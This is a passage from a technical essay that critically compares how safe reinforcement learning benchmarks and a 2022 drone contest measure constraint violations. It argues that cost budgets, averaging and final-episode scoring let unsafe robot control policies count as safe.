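Final scores leave out how an agent behaved during training. To show that behavior, Ji and colleagues sort episode costs from training into bands around the limit, from "Strongly Safe" to "Strongly Unsafe", and chart the share of each algorithm's results in each band. Because the bands are relative to the limit, a "Strongly Safe" result can still include unsafe steps.

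PPO-Lagrangian spends more of its training than CPO at both extremes, because its cost swings above and below the limit. The PID version of the Lagrangian method damps these swings and spends more of its training in the "Safe" band. Ji and colleagues see a possible drawback to a large "Strongly Safe" share, since an overly cautious policy may perform its task badly.

The *Case Study* page of OmniSafe, a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms from an overlapping team, measures oscillation in two ways. The first, *extremes*, is the largest constraint violation during training. The second, *distributions*, is how often the cost stays below the limit. In OmniSafe's tests on four tasks, PPO-Lagrangian had large extremes, and the PID version had much smaller ones.

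Looking at the worst case is an improvement on an average, but the page's plots leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the rest. This can remove rare, severe episodes, which are the most important ones to keep in a plot of safety results. Suppose an agent has a cost of 250 in one episode out of 20 and zero in the others. The mean is 12.5 and the standard deviation about 54, so the bad episodes lie more than four standard deviations above the mean. The filter would delete all of them, and the agent would appear to have no unsafe steps. The same happens to any fixed cost that occurs in fewer than one in ten episodes if the others have zero cost.

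### DSRL: the same rule for agents that learn from recordings

In *offline* reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, and it avoids causing harm during training by not acting until training is over. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, a collection of such recordings for 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from a similar suite called Bullet-Safety-Gym and 9 from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

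DSRL scores the return by its position between the lowest and highest returns on record for the task, so one badly trained reference agent can't distort it. The cost score is

$$C_{\text{normalised}} = \frac{C_\pi + \epsilon}{\kappa + \epsilon},$$

where $C_\pi$ is the policy's average episode cost, $\kappa$ is the limit and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Liu and colleagues write that an agent must not violate any safety constraint, and they rank this above every other requirement. Their test is much weaker. They mark an agent as safe when its normalised cost is below 1, which is once again a limit on an average. With a limit of zero, their formula gives a perfect agent a score of exactly 1, so a strict reading of "below 1" would fail it.

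DSRL also trains each algorithm at three cost limits, with three random seeds per limit, and reports the mean of all the scores. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives these limits as 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two suites. On a Safety-Gymnasium task, an algorithm that ignores the requested limit and always produces a cost of 30 would score 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375, for a mean of 0.875. DSRL would mark it as safe, although its cost exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

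Later work has kept the rule but tightened the limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, November 2026) uses a single limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 for the others. A policy is safe if its normalised cost, averaged over three training runs of 20 evaluation episodes each, is at most 1. The tighter limits moved the simplest baseline, which imitates all the recorded behaviour, from safe to unsafe on the level 1 Goal task with the Car robot. Its normalised cost was 0.33 in the 2023 results and 1.54 in the 2026 results, although the method had not changed.

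Keswani and colleagues' own method, FOCAL, aims for a stricter standard of safety than the one they use to test it. It uses the recordings to estimate which states still allow the agent to avoid every future violation. It seeks return in those states and tries to reduce violations in the others. They use the standard scoring so that others can compare results, and they state that it measures average cost, not safety in every state. By this standard, FOCAL is safe on all 26 tasks they report.

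One of those passes is doubtful. On the level 2 Goal task with the Car robot, FOCAL's normalised cost averages 0.65 over three training runs, below the limit of 1, but the standard deviation is 1.10. Because costs can't be negative, one run must have scored about 1.9 and the other two close to zero. FOCAL passes on average even though one of its three policies incurred nearly twice the permitted cost, and someone who deploys a single policy could get that one.

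### GUARD and CRAX

A cost score of 1 means different things in different benchmarks. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with a wide choice of robots, tasks and constraints, reports return, cost and cost rate relative to those of TRPO, which ignores costs. A score of 1 there means as much cost as TRPO, while in Safety-Gymnasium and DSRL it means a cost exactly at the limit. In the level 1 Circle task with the Doggo robot, PPO's cost was 33 times Safety-Gymnasium's limit. If the reference agent were that unsafe, a policy that halved its cost would score 0.5 on GUARD's scale and about 17 on Safety-Gymnasium's.

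*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) returns to the cost limit. A policy counts as safe if its average cost over 128 evaluation episodes is below 25. The benchmark's eight tasks, some inherited from Safety-Gymnasium and some new, come at three levels of difficulty. Released in June 2026, it runs its simulations on graphics processors, at up to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak speed.

CRAX applies that figure to five types of constraint, covering hazards, speed, height, contact and boundaries, and their costs have different shapes:

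- **Velocity** charges a fixed amount for each step above the speed limit.
- **Height**, where a humanoid has to walk under a low ceiling, charges in proportion to how far the robot rises above the permitted height.
- **Pathway** charges the square of how deep a foot lands in a hazard, so a foot halfway between the edge and the centre costs a quarter as much as one at the centre. Falling over adds a further cost.
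- **Lift** requires a six-legged robot to keep certain feet off the ground, and charges for each of those feet that touches it.

The same budget allows very different amounts of unsafe behaviour in different tasks. If the fixed amounts are all 1, a budget of 25 allows 25 steps of speeding in Velocity and 100 halfway missteps in Pathway, but a robot in Lift that keeps three forbidden feet on the floor uses it up in nine steps.

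Tomilin and colleagues compare eight algorithms on all 24 combinations of task and level. They report how often each algorithm was safe and how often it "won" by earning the highest return among the safe algorithms. P3O, in the table below, raises a penalty when the agent breaks the constraint, and FOCOPS limits the size of each policy update.

| Algorithm | Share of environments where safe | Wins |
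|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| PPO (no constraint) | 12% | 2 |

P3O has the most wins, although it exceeds the cost limit of 25 in more than a quarter of the environments. Exceeding the limit only stops an algorithm from winning that environment, so a riskier algorithm can still lead the table if it is safe often enough. PPO, which ignores costs, has as many wins as PPO-Lagrangian. This is possible because the limit is sometimes too loose to constrain anything, since even PPO ends up within it at level 1 of Height and Pathway.

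Users can adjust the budget. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and it adapted to each. Its return fell much more when the budget was cut from 25 to 15 than it rose when the budget was raised from 25 to 35.

They also bring back a measure of safety during training. If $\hat C(t)$ is the policy's average episode cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, then

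$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\bigr)\, dt.$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost overshoot averaged half the budget $d$ over training. Like the measure that Stooke and colleagues used in 2020, it ignores cost within the budget, but it still shows differences that final scores don't. In the level 1 Velocity task with a humanoid, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version and P3O all finished within the budget after exceeding it earlier in training, and P3O's average overshoot was larger than the budget.

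Because CRAX is fast, Tomilin and colleagues could also check how reliable results from a few training runs are. They trained every algorithm 20 times on each level 1 task and calculated 95% confidence intervals for average final return and cost. With three runs, the interval extended about 40% to either side of the average, and with five runs about 22%. On two tasks, the first three runs happened to be so similar that they gave a narrower interval than all 20 did. TRPO-Lagrangian's cost in PointGoal1 is only 9% below the limit, so if results vary as much in Safety-Gymnasium as in CRAX, three or even five runs are too few to tell whether the algorithm complies.

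## How does safe-control-gym record violations, and what did its 2022 contest require?

The Toronto suite, safe-control-gym, records after each time step whether the controller has broken any constraint. It has no cost budget, whereas Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and CRAX all compare an average cost with a limit.

Yuan and colleagues had to accommodate both control engineers, who usually start from equations describing the robot, and reinforcement learning researchers, who usually work without them. Brunke and colleagues, from the same group, had reviewed work from both communities and found that researchers tested their methods in settings as different as abstract numerical examples, grid worlds and physics simulators, and that only a minority released their code.

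The controller balances the cart-pole by pushing the cart along a track. The one-dimensional quadrotor can only move up and down, and the two-dimensional one flies in a vertical plane and can tilt. Yuan and colleagues later added a quadrotor that flies in three dimensions. In each system, the controller either brings the robot to a fixed target state and holds it there (*stabilisation*) or follows a moving reference point along a path such as a circle or a figure of eight (*tracking*).

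The standard return is

$$J_r = -\frac12\sum_{i=0}^{L}(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}})^\top Q\,(x_i-x_i^{\text{ref}}) \;-\; \frac12\sum_{i=0}^{L-1}(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}})^\top R\,(u_i-u_i^{\text{ref}}),$$

where $x_i$ is the state at step $i$, $u_i$ is the action, and the reference values are the ones the controller should match. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set how much each kind of error counts. A perfect controller has a return of 0. Control engineers call the sum without the minus signs a "cost", but it measures error in the task and has nothing to do with safety.

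### Equations, constraints and disturbances

At the start of each episode, the environment gives the controller the robot's equations of motion and the constraints in symbolic form, so a program can differentiate them or use them to plan. Neither Safety Gym nor Safety-Gymnasium does this. For the one-dimensional quadrotor, the equation is

$$\ddot z = \frac{T}{m} - g,$$

where $z$ is the height, $T$ the thrust, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration due to gravity.

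Suppose the drone has to stay below 2 metres, and it is at 1.5 metres, climbing at 4 metres per second. Even with the motors off, it will rise another $v^2/2g \approx 0.82$ metres and break the constraint. At 3 metres per second, it would rise only 0.46 metres and stop just below the limit. A controller that has the equation can calculate this before it flies, while an agent without it has to learn from experience, which probably includes violating the constraint.

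The equations are only as accurate as their parameters, and researchers can deliberately make those parameters wrong by varying the drone's mass or the pole's length. They can also add noise or sudden jolts to the actions or measurements, and push the robot with an outside force such as wind. All these settings go in a configuration file, so another group can repeat the test. According to Yuan and colleagues' comparison, Safety Gym varies only the initial state, and its only disturbances come from adversaries in the environment.

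### A constraint on every step, reported as a fraction of time

In safe-control-gym, a constraint is a function $c^j$ of the state and the action that must satisfy

$$c^j(x_i, u_i) \le 0 \qquad \text{for all } i \in \{0, \dots, L\}.$$

For the ceiling, $c = z - 2$. The function can include the action, so a researcher can also limit the thrust, which Safety Gym's constraints on states cannot do directly.

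This is a hard constraint, but Yuan and colleagues report the fraction of time in violation, which can make a breach hard to see. A controller with one unsafe step in a 500-step episode has failed to meet the constraint as written, but its fraction is 0.2%, which is hard to distinguish from zero on a chart. The fraction also doesn't measure severity. The value of $c$ shows how far the drone is above the ceiling, but a step spent one centimetre above it adds as much to the fraction as a step spent one metre above it.

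The share of time a controller spends in violation also depends on whether the episode continues after a violation. In a cart-pole test by Brunke and colleagues, the first violation ended the episode. A controller that always fails on its 10th step would then be in violation 10% of the time, and one that always fails on its 100th step only 1%, although neither ever completes an episode safely. A count of violations is more informative in this setting because it equals the number of failed episodes.

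Yuan and colleagues separately report tracking error, the amount of training data, time spent violating constraints and robustness to disturbances. They give no formula for combining these measures and no threshold at which a controller counts as safe. Anyone who wants a ranking has to decide how much violation to accept, and zero is one choice.

### Four controllers on the cart-pole

Yuan and colleagues compared four methods on cart-pole stabilisation. One is plain PPO, the algorithm Safety Gym used as its reference agent. Another is GP-MPC, which combines *model predictive control* with a *Gaussian process*. Model predictive control plans a few steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The Gaussian process is a statistical model that learns the errors in the equations and estimates its own uncertainty.

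| Method | How it handles the constraints | Starts with equations? | Time in violation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | It has no mechanism for them | No | Lower than at the start, but higher than for GP-MPC and the barrier function |
| PPO with a safety layer | A network trained beforehand replaces risky actions with the nearest ones it predicts to be safe | No | Similar to GP-MPC |
| GP-MPC | It plans within limits that it tightens where its predictions are uncertain | Yes | Low |
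| Learned control barrier function | A filter changes actions as little as possible to keep the state in a safe set, and learns to correct for errors in the equations | Yes | Similar to GP-MPC |

The two methods that started with equations needed far fewer training examples than PPO with a safety layer, even though their parameters were deliberately overestimated. Equations also helped task performance. The reinforcement learning algorithms needed about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience to match the error GP-MPC had before any training. Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's efficiency largely to its reasonable starting model, so the comparison doesn't show that it is the better learner.

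Plain PPO reduced its violations even though it has no mechanism for avoiding them, probably because balancing the pole near a target already keeps the system away from most limits. Later results fit this explanation. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, added a safety filter to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and recorded no violations in cart-pole stabilisation or tracking. The filtered agent's return matched or exceeded the unfiltered agent's on these tasks.

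The same filter worked less well on Safety-Gymnasium's running robots. Its learned model was less accurate there, and it often relaxed its safety condition because it found no action within the motors' limits that met the condition. Kushwaha and Biron state that the filter does not certify safety when this happens. Zero violations on the cart-pole are therefore weak evidence that the filter would keep harder-to-control robots safe.

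Earlier experiments by Brunke and colleagues show how a wrong model can cause a violation. They gave a linear predictive controller a quadrotor model with 150% of the true mass. The model predicted a sluggish response to full thrust, but the real drone was lighter and quickly crossed the position limit. GP-MPC started with the same model, learned its error from 80 seconds of data, and stayed inside the limit by a margin based on a 95% confidence interval, which makes a violation unlikely but not impossible. In their cart-pole test, they trained each version of PPO on more than nine hours of simulated experience, though the two tasks are too different to compare directly.

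### A reference path that breaks the constraints

In one tracking task, Yuan and colleagues made the constraints narrower than the path the two-dimensional quadrotor was supposed to follow. They call the task "impossible" because no controller can follow the whole path without violating the constraints.

Following a path accurately can conflict with staying within a safety limit. In an invented example, suppose a reference point moves at constant speed around a circle with a radius of 1 metre, and the drone's horizontal position must stay within 0.8 metres of the centre. A drone that follows the circle perfectly has no tracking error but violates the limit about 41% of the time. A safe drone has to cut off both sides of the circle, so it is at least 0.2 metres from the reference point when that point is furthest left or right.

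In this test, a linear predictive controller with overestimated parameters violated the constraints. GP-MPC satisfied them by giving up some tracking accuracy. PPO with a safety layer reduced its violations but struggled to balance constraint satisfaction with tracking accuracy, although it had done as well as GP-MPC on the cart-pole. A task where safety and return conflict can show differences between methods that look equally safe when the two align.

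### The 2022 drone contest

Toronto's Dynamic Systems Lab, which developed safe-control-gym, used it to run a contest at IROS 2022, a major robotics conference. According to the lab's *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, 36 teams registered and 9 took part in the final phase.

The robot was a Crazyflie, a very small quadrotor. It had to fly through a set of gates in a fixed order, avoid obstacles, and then hover at a target. It also had to stay inside the flight arena and use only feasible actions. Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition*, describe five stages:

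| Stage | What varied | New values for each episode? |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0 | Nothing | No |
| Level 1 | The drone's mass and inertia | No |
| Level 2 | Mass, inertia, and the positions of gates and obstacles | No |
| Level 3 | The same as level 2 | Yes |
| Real flight | A real drone, with shifted gates and obstacles | No |

Controllers received the equations of motion, the constraints, the approximate positions of the gates and obstacles, and the probability distributions of the errors in those positions. They received a gate's exact position only when the drone came within 0.45 metres of it. The contest instructions, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, also state that the organisers would choose the random seed at the time of the competition, so teams could not prepare for one particular layout.

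The organisers first announced that they would deduct points for each violation and weight the score by how cluttered the course was. Under the stricter final rule, an episode counted as completed only if it had no collisions and no constraint violations, regardless of speed.

The final rule was weaker in another respect. The organisers had originally announced that they would check for violations during learning as well as testing. In the final version, they judged safety only on the last episode of each level, and each team chose how many episodes to use. At level 2, where the layout stayed the same between episodes, a controller could have crashed repeatedly while finding the gates, which safe exploration is meant to prevent, and still earned full marks with one clean flight at the end.

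### How the points worked

At every stage, the organisers ranked the controllers that had completed the task by how fast they finished the last episode, and gave the top three 20, 10 and 5 points. They awarded the same points in a second ranking, for efficiency, based on the lowest total of flight time and learning computation time over all the episodes in the stage. Crashes in earlier episodes therefore affected the score only through the time those episodes took.

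A zero-violation rule that covers a single episode can still reward risk. Suppose a careful controller always finishes cleanly and comes second, which earns 10 points for speed. A faster controller would come first and earn 20 points, but it crashes in one flight out of five. Its expected score is $0.8 \times 20 = 16$ points, so a team that wants to win should enter the faster one. Counting only speed points, this holds as long as the faster controller finishes cleanly more than half the time.

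The teams faced this trade-off. The team from the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) found that aggressive settings lowered its success rate and cautious ones slowed it down. Team Ekuflie, from the robotics company Ekumen in Argentina, ran its controller 100 times at level 3. It had collisions in 2% of runs and constraint violations in 4%, so between 4% and 6% of runs were unsafe. Most of the constraint violations happened because the random starting position put the drone too close to the edge of the arena, so a good controller could have lost its points through bad luck. Team H2, from Singapore, tested its entry on ten scenarios of its own, three times each, and reported a success rate of 90%.

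### Results

The first number in each cell below is the score for safety and speed, and the second is the score for efficiency.

| Team | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Real flight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H2 | 5 + 20 | 5 + 20 | 10 + 20 | 10 + 20 | 20 + 20 | 150 |
| Ekuflie | 10 + 10 | 10 + 10 | 20 + 10 | 20 + 10 | 5 + 10 | 115 |
| USTC | 20 + 5 | 20 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 | 10 + 5 | 85 |

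A controller had to complete a stage to earn points for it, so all three scoring teams had a violation-free last episode at every level and in real flight. Teetaert and colleagues published scores for only these three. Because these teams took every scoring place, the results don't show whether any of the other six finalists completed a stage.

H2 won the contest because it took the full 20 efficiency points at every stage. The top three all had clean safety records on the episodes that counted, so safety did not separate them. On safety and speed points alone, Ekuflie would have won with 65, ahead of USTC with 60 and H2 with 50.

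The efficiency points also discouraged learning, which the contest was meant to promote. One participant complained that the scoring penalised teams for spending time learning to improve. None of the top three entries used reinforcement learning to train its flying policy. H2 planned smooth curves through the gates and replanned when it learned a gate's exact position, and Ekuflie used a form of model predictive control. USTC also planned its path in advance, but it trained a small neural network on 16 recorded flights to estimate the error in the drone's mass. In a survey afterwards, participants rated the contest's relevance to robotics at 4.5 out of 5, to safety at 3.4 and to learning at 3.1.

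H2's winning entry had no proof of safety. When its planned path came too close to an obstacle, the program added a waypoint farther from it, but the team acknowledged that the new path might still pass through the margin around the obstacle. The method worked as long as the margin was large enough and the obstacles were sparse.

### From simulation to the real drone

Before the contest, the organisers checked the simulator by flying seven test controllers 30 times each on real drones. The simulated and real paths differed by less than 5 centimetres on average. The contest entries' real flights matched the simulation less closely, and the order of the teams changed. Ekuflie had been fastest at levels 2 and 3 but was slowest in real flight, while H2 moved up to first.

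*Advancing Reproducibility, Benchmarks, and Education with Remote Sim2real* (Teetaert, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives real flight times of about 11 seconds for H2 and about 21 seconds for Ekuflie. Ekuflie took 10 to 11.5 seconds in its 100 simulated runs at level 3. USTC took 15.9 seconds in real flight, compared with 9.7 to 12.5 in simulation.

Computing time was the main problem. The simulator measured how long each controller took to choose an action and issued warnings, but it enforced no limit. A slow controller could therefore take as long as it needed to plan in simulation, then fall behind when controlling a real drone. USTC's controller lagged a few seconds behind its simulated flight, and Ekuflie's switched to a more cautious mode. The organisers planned to enforce time limits in future versions.

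These delays slowed the teams down, but all three still had a clean scored flight. On a tighter course, a late command could have caused a collision. A contest that allows unlimited computing time in simulation can therefore certify as safe a flight that the same program could not reproduce on a real drone.

### Later contests

The organisers reused the obstacle course in a graduate class at the University of Toronto in early 2023, with a different safety rule. Eight student teams planned paths for a real drone through four gates and around four obstacles. The task was easier than in 2022 because all the gates were at the same height and in known positions. Each team had three attempts, and its fastest safe flight counted. An unsafe flight still earned nothing, but a team that crashed twice could be scored on its third flight without a penalty.

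All eight teams completed the course, and less than a second separated the winner from the runner-up. As students tried faster flights, some drones crashed on paths that had worked in simulation. Only the best of three flights counted, so a team that finished its first flight safely had reason to risk going faster on the next two.

Since 2023, the Technical University of Munich has twice run a drone-racing course based on the 2022 contest. Ten student teams competed in simulation on a public leaderboard, then raced real drones at the end of term. Teetaert and colleagues describe the format in their 2024 article but don't explain how a collision affected a team's result, so it is unclear whether the course kept the zero-violation rule.

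The *ICRA 2023 BARN Challenge*, George Mason University's contest for ground robots, instead scored safety over repeated trials. It ranked teams by how often and how quickly they reached the goal without a collision. The winner succeeded in 9 of 9 real-world trials, the runner-up in 6 and the third team in 5. Under the 2022 drone rule, the runner-up could have earned full marks for safety if its last trial had been one of its 6 successes.

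## Why do these benchmarks allow some violations?

An agent can take unsafe steps and still pass Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, DSRL or CRAX. This tolerance has three sources, which are easy to confuse because a typical result involves all three.

| Source of tolerance | What it allows | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Unsafe steps while the agent is still learning | A rule that counts every unsafe step from the start of training |
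| The final policy | Unsafe steps in an ordinary episode after training, up to the budget | A budget of zero |
| Averaging | A very bad episode, if safer episodes offset it | A limit that every episode has to meet |

Removing one source of permitted violations can leave others in place. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) study a rule under which the total cost of every episode must stay within the budget with probability one. Safe episodes can then no longer offset a bad one, but with a budget of 25 a robot could still be unsafe for 25 steps in every episode. Wagner and colleagues want a final policy with no unsafe steps, which removes both the budget and the averaging. They don't address violations during training because they assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. The 2022 drone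 contest similarly judged safety only on the last episode of each level.

### Learning about danger from experience

Ray and colleagues begin their paper by stating that robots working with people should never injure anyone while exploring. Yet they expect unsafe steps during training and compare agents by how often these occur. They explain that a standard *model-free* learner, which has no model for predicting the results of its actions, has to keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

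The claim is about learners without a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. PPO, for example, updates its policy from the latest batch of episodes and then discards the batch. If nothing unsafe happened in that batch, it contains little information about which actions would have been unsafe. A replay buffer lets an agent learn repeatedly from an old accident, but the accident still has to happen once. In offline learning, the agent learns from recordings, but the robot that made them had to take the unsafe steps.

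The way the benchmarks assign costs makes this worse. Wagner and colleagues point out that in Safety-Gymnasium's Goal and Push tasks, the agent incurs a cost only when it touches a hazard. A near miss incurs no cost, so the agent gets no warning that it is close to a violation.

Sootla and colleagues consider it next to impossible for a model-free learner to avoid violations completely, and call an initial burst of them inevitable with their own method. They found that lower budgets usually produced smaller bursts, perhaps because the agent quickly learns which actions are extremely unsafe. They therefore start with a strict budget and relax it during training, from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 in their Safety Gym tests. Adding this schedule to the PID version of the Lagrangian method generally lowered the cost rate without changing the return much. They see no way to remove the burst entirely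 without further assumptions about the environment.

This is a good reason to tolerate unsafe steps during training, but only for learners that start with no knowledge of the environment. Controllers in safe-control-gym receive the equations of motion, and some designs check each action against a model before taking it. The argument also doesn't justify a positive budget for the final policy, because a trained agent no longer needs to learn where the hazards are.

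### Costs that a system can afford

Some costs are acceptable in moderation. Wagner and colleagues oppose positive budgets for catastrophic events but accept them for wear and resource use. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks*, likewise consider a limit on an episode's total cost suitable for energy consumption. An energy budget of zero would make no sense, since a robot can't move without using energy.

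But the suites apply their budgets to other kinds of cost, such as collisions and speeding. Speeding is a borderline case. Wagner and colleagues say an autonomous vehicle must never speed in a safety-critical zone.

Ray and colleagues' argument that safety requirements have a natural stopping point could apply to these costs too. They describe safety engineering as avoiding hazards, meaning circumstances that lead to harm. Being in a hazard is not yet harm. If each step in a hazard carries a one-in-a-million chance of injury, 25 such steps carry a risk of about 1 in 40,000 per episode, and a designer might reasonably decide that reducing it further isn't worthwhile. If the chance is 1 in 100 per step, the same 25 steps injure someone in about 22% of episodes.

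The stopping point therefore depends on how much harm an unsafe step is likely to cause. Hazards in Safety Gym have no physical effect, so the environment gives no basis for estimating that harm. Some positive budget may be right for a real machine, but this argument gives no reason to choose 25.

### A limit that algorithms can work with

Expected total cost has the same mathematical form as expected return, so algorithms can estimate and reduce it with the methods they already use to increase return. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $\tau$ for an episode and $C(\tau)$ for its total cost, then

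$$\nabla_\theta J_c(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\,C(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\bigr].$$

The left side is the direction of parameter change that raises expected cost fastest. The agent can estimate the right side by averaging over the episodes it has run, and it then adjusts the policy's parameters in the opposite direction.

This doesn't require a positive budget, or even a limit on total cost. The probability that an episode contains any unsafe step is also the expectation of a number that is 1 for an unsafe episode and 0 for a safe one, so the same formula works with that number in place of $C(\tau)$.

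As the agent becomes safer, its episodes provide less information about the remaining risk. Suppose one episode in 1,000 contains an unsafe step and the agent collects 30 episodes between updates, as the Point and Car robots did in Safety Gym. About 97% of its batches will contain no cost. In those batches every $C(\tau)$ is zero, so the estimated gradient is also zero and the agent learns nothing about the remaining risk. At an average cost of 25, most batches contain plenty of information.

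Zhang and colleagues report that agents given a total-cost limit close to zero often either fail to improve or end up with a cost well above zero. Over thousands of steps, a single violation is enough to exceed the limit, and the total doesn't identify which action caused it. Wagner and colleagues also point out that Lagrangian methods lower their penalty only when cost is below the limit, which can't happen when the limit is zero, so the result depends heavily on the penalty's starting value.

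With a positive budget, the right action can depend on how much of the budget the agent has already used. Sootla and colleagues give the example of two routes that cross on their way through a hazard. Each route stays within the budget, but a robot that switches from one to the other at the crossing exceeds it. If the policy's only input is the robot's position, it has no information about which route the robot took to the crossing. They solve this by adding the remaining budget to the agent's input. With a budget of zero, this would be unnecessary, since the remaining budget is zero until the first violation.

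Averages also become less informative when a few episodes account for much of the cost. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) says this is common in safe reinforcement learning because one accident tends to lead to others. For example, a robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position on its next steps.

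All these are reasons to train an agent with a positive budget, but they don't show that an agent that stays within the budget is safe. A benchmark could let researchers train with any budget and still test the final policy against a limit of zero.

### Telling algorithms apart

A benchmark in which every algorithm fails is of little use for comparing them. Li and colleagues therefore give harder tasks higher limits, which they describe as standard practice. They argue that a single limit for all tasks would be too loose to matter on the easy ones and impossible to meet on the hard ones. To check, they repeated their experiments with a limit of 20 on all six tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs, produced these results:

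| Task | Usual limit | Return at usual limit | Return at 20 | Cost at usual limit | Cost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 2,803 | 4.82 | 20.78 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 3,075 | 4.88 | 19.54 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 6,248 | 5.03 | 19.68 |
| Goal | 20 | 23.50 | 23.50 | 20.70 | 20.70 |
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 1.81 | 36.17 | 19.82 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 2.62 | 38.25 | 18.50 |

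Returns on Push and Button fell sharply, but less than Li and colleagues suggest. They write that returns fell to near zero for all methods, which made the methods indistinguishable. PPO-Lagrangian kept 38% of its return on Push and 29% on Button. The other three methods had to infer the costs from judgements about which of two episodes was safer. The return of PbCRL, which Li and colleagues designed, fell from 3.20 to 1.77 on Push and from 8.73 to 1.78 on Button.

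Some differences between the methods also remained. PPO-BT, a simpler method of the same kind, still failed on both tasks, with costs of 28.21 and 25.72. Li and colleagues give no margins of error for the single-limit results, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

In the first three rows, all speed-limit tasks, raising the budget from 5 to 20 increased the return by at most 7%. The agents still used up the extra allowance, and the number of unsafe steps roughly quadrupled.

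The experiment supports the claim that a benchmark needs limits suited to its tasks to distinguish between algorithms. But those limits reflect how hard a task is, not how much harm a violation would do. Button has the highest limit because it is the hardest task, though hitting a moving obstacle is no less harmful in a hard task than in an easy one.

Designers could instead keep the limit low and make the tasks easier, for example by removing some obstacles. Li and colleagues' two driving tasks suggest that a low limit can still separate methods. With a limit of 0.1, PbCRL stayed within the limit on both tasks, PPO-BT exceeded it, and the third method was so conservative that it got less reward. However, the driving tasks may measure cost on a different scale, so their limit of 0.1 is not directly comparable with the limit of 20 in the robot tasks.

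Li and colleagues also apply their limits loosely. PPO-Lagrangian's average cost was slightly over the usual limit on Goal and Push, but they still describe it as satisfying the constraints.

### The case against a positive budget

Wagner and colleagues object that no amount of a cost is acceptable when it stands for a catastrophe. Their example is robots near people, where collisions must not happen. A defender of budgets could fairly reply that no real machine is entirely free of risk, so its true limit must be slightly above zero. But this supports only a very small probability of an accident per episode, whereas a budget of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps in every episode.

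Their second objection is that a positive budget confuses part of the problem with a setting of the algorithm. A safety requirement should specify what counts as a solution and stay the same whichever algorithm someone tries. A *hyperparameter*, such as the learning rate, is a setting that researchers adjust until training works well. Ray and colleagues themselves call the cost limit a "human-selected hyperparameter". If researchers raise the limit until their agent earns a reasonable return, they have changed the safety requirement to suit the algorithm.

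To show the effect, Wagner and colleagues trained existing algorithms with limits of 0 and 15. The results below are for three of them in the level 2 Circle task with the Car robot. C-TRPO is a trust-region method related to CPO, and "safe return" is the average return, counting every episode with a violation as zero.

| Algorithm | Violation-free episodes, limit 0 | Violation-free episodes, limit 15 | Safe return, limit 0 | Safe return, limit 15 |
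|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 81% | 44% | 11 | 6.8 |
| CPO | 99% | 54% | 0.96 | 8.3 |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 69% | 0.54 | 11 |

All three became much less safe with the higher limit. The change was even greater in a speed-limit task with the Swimmer robot, where CPO's share of violation-free episodes fell from 99% to 0.1%. Wagner and colleagues conclude that on easier tasks like these, a higher limit reduces safety without substantially improving reward. For CPO and C-TRPO, the table contradicts the claim about reward. With a limit of zero, they rarely violated the constraint but hardly performed the task, and the higher limit allowed them to learn it.

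### Can users choose their own budget?

One reply to these objections is that anyone who needs a cost limit stricter than 25 can train an agent with one. For example, *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets the permissible cost to zero on Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks.

This answers the complaint that the software forces a particular standard on its users. It is less helpful to someone choosing an algorithm from published results, because the ranking can depend on the limit. In the Circle results above, TRPO-Lagrangian's safe return is about 20 times C-TRPO's when the limit is zero, but at a limit of 15, C-TRPO has both the higher safe return and the larger share of violation-free episodes. A reader who needs an agent for a zero limit but sees only the results for 15 would probably pick C-TRPO, which has almost no safe return at zero.

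Many published comparisons still use the conventional cost limit of 25. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, from February 2026, calls this Safety-Gymnasium's "native cost limit", although the original Safety Gym let users choose the limit. Changing the limit means retraining every algorithm, and often retuning it, so a user can't rely on the published scores to find the best algorithm for a stricter limit.

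### A limit at every step

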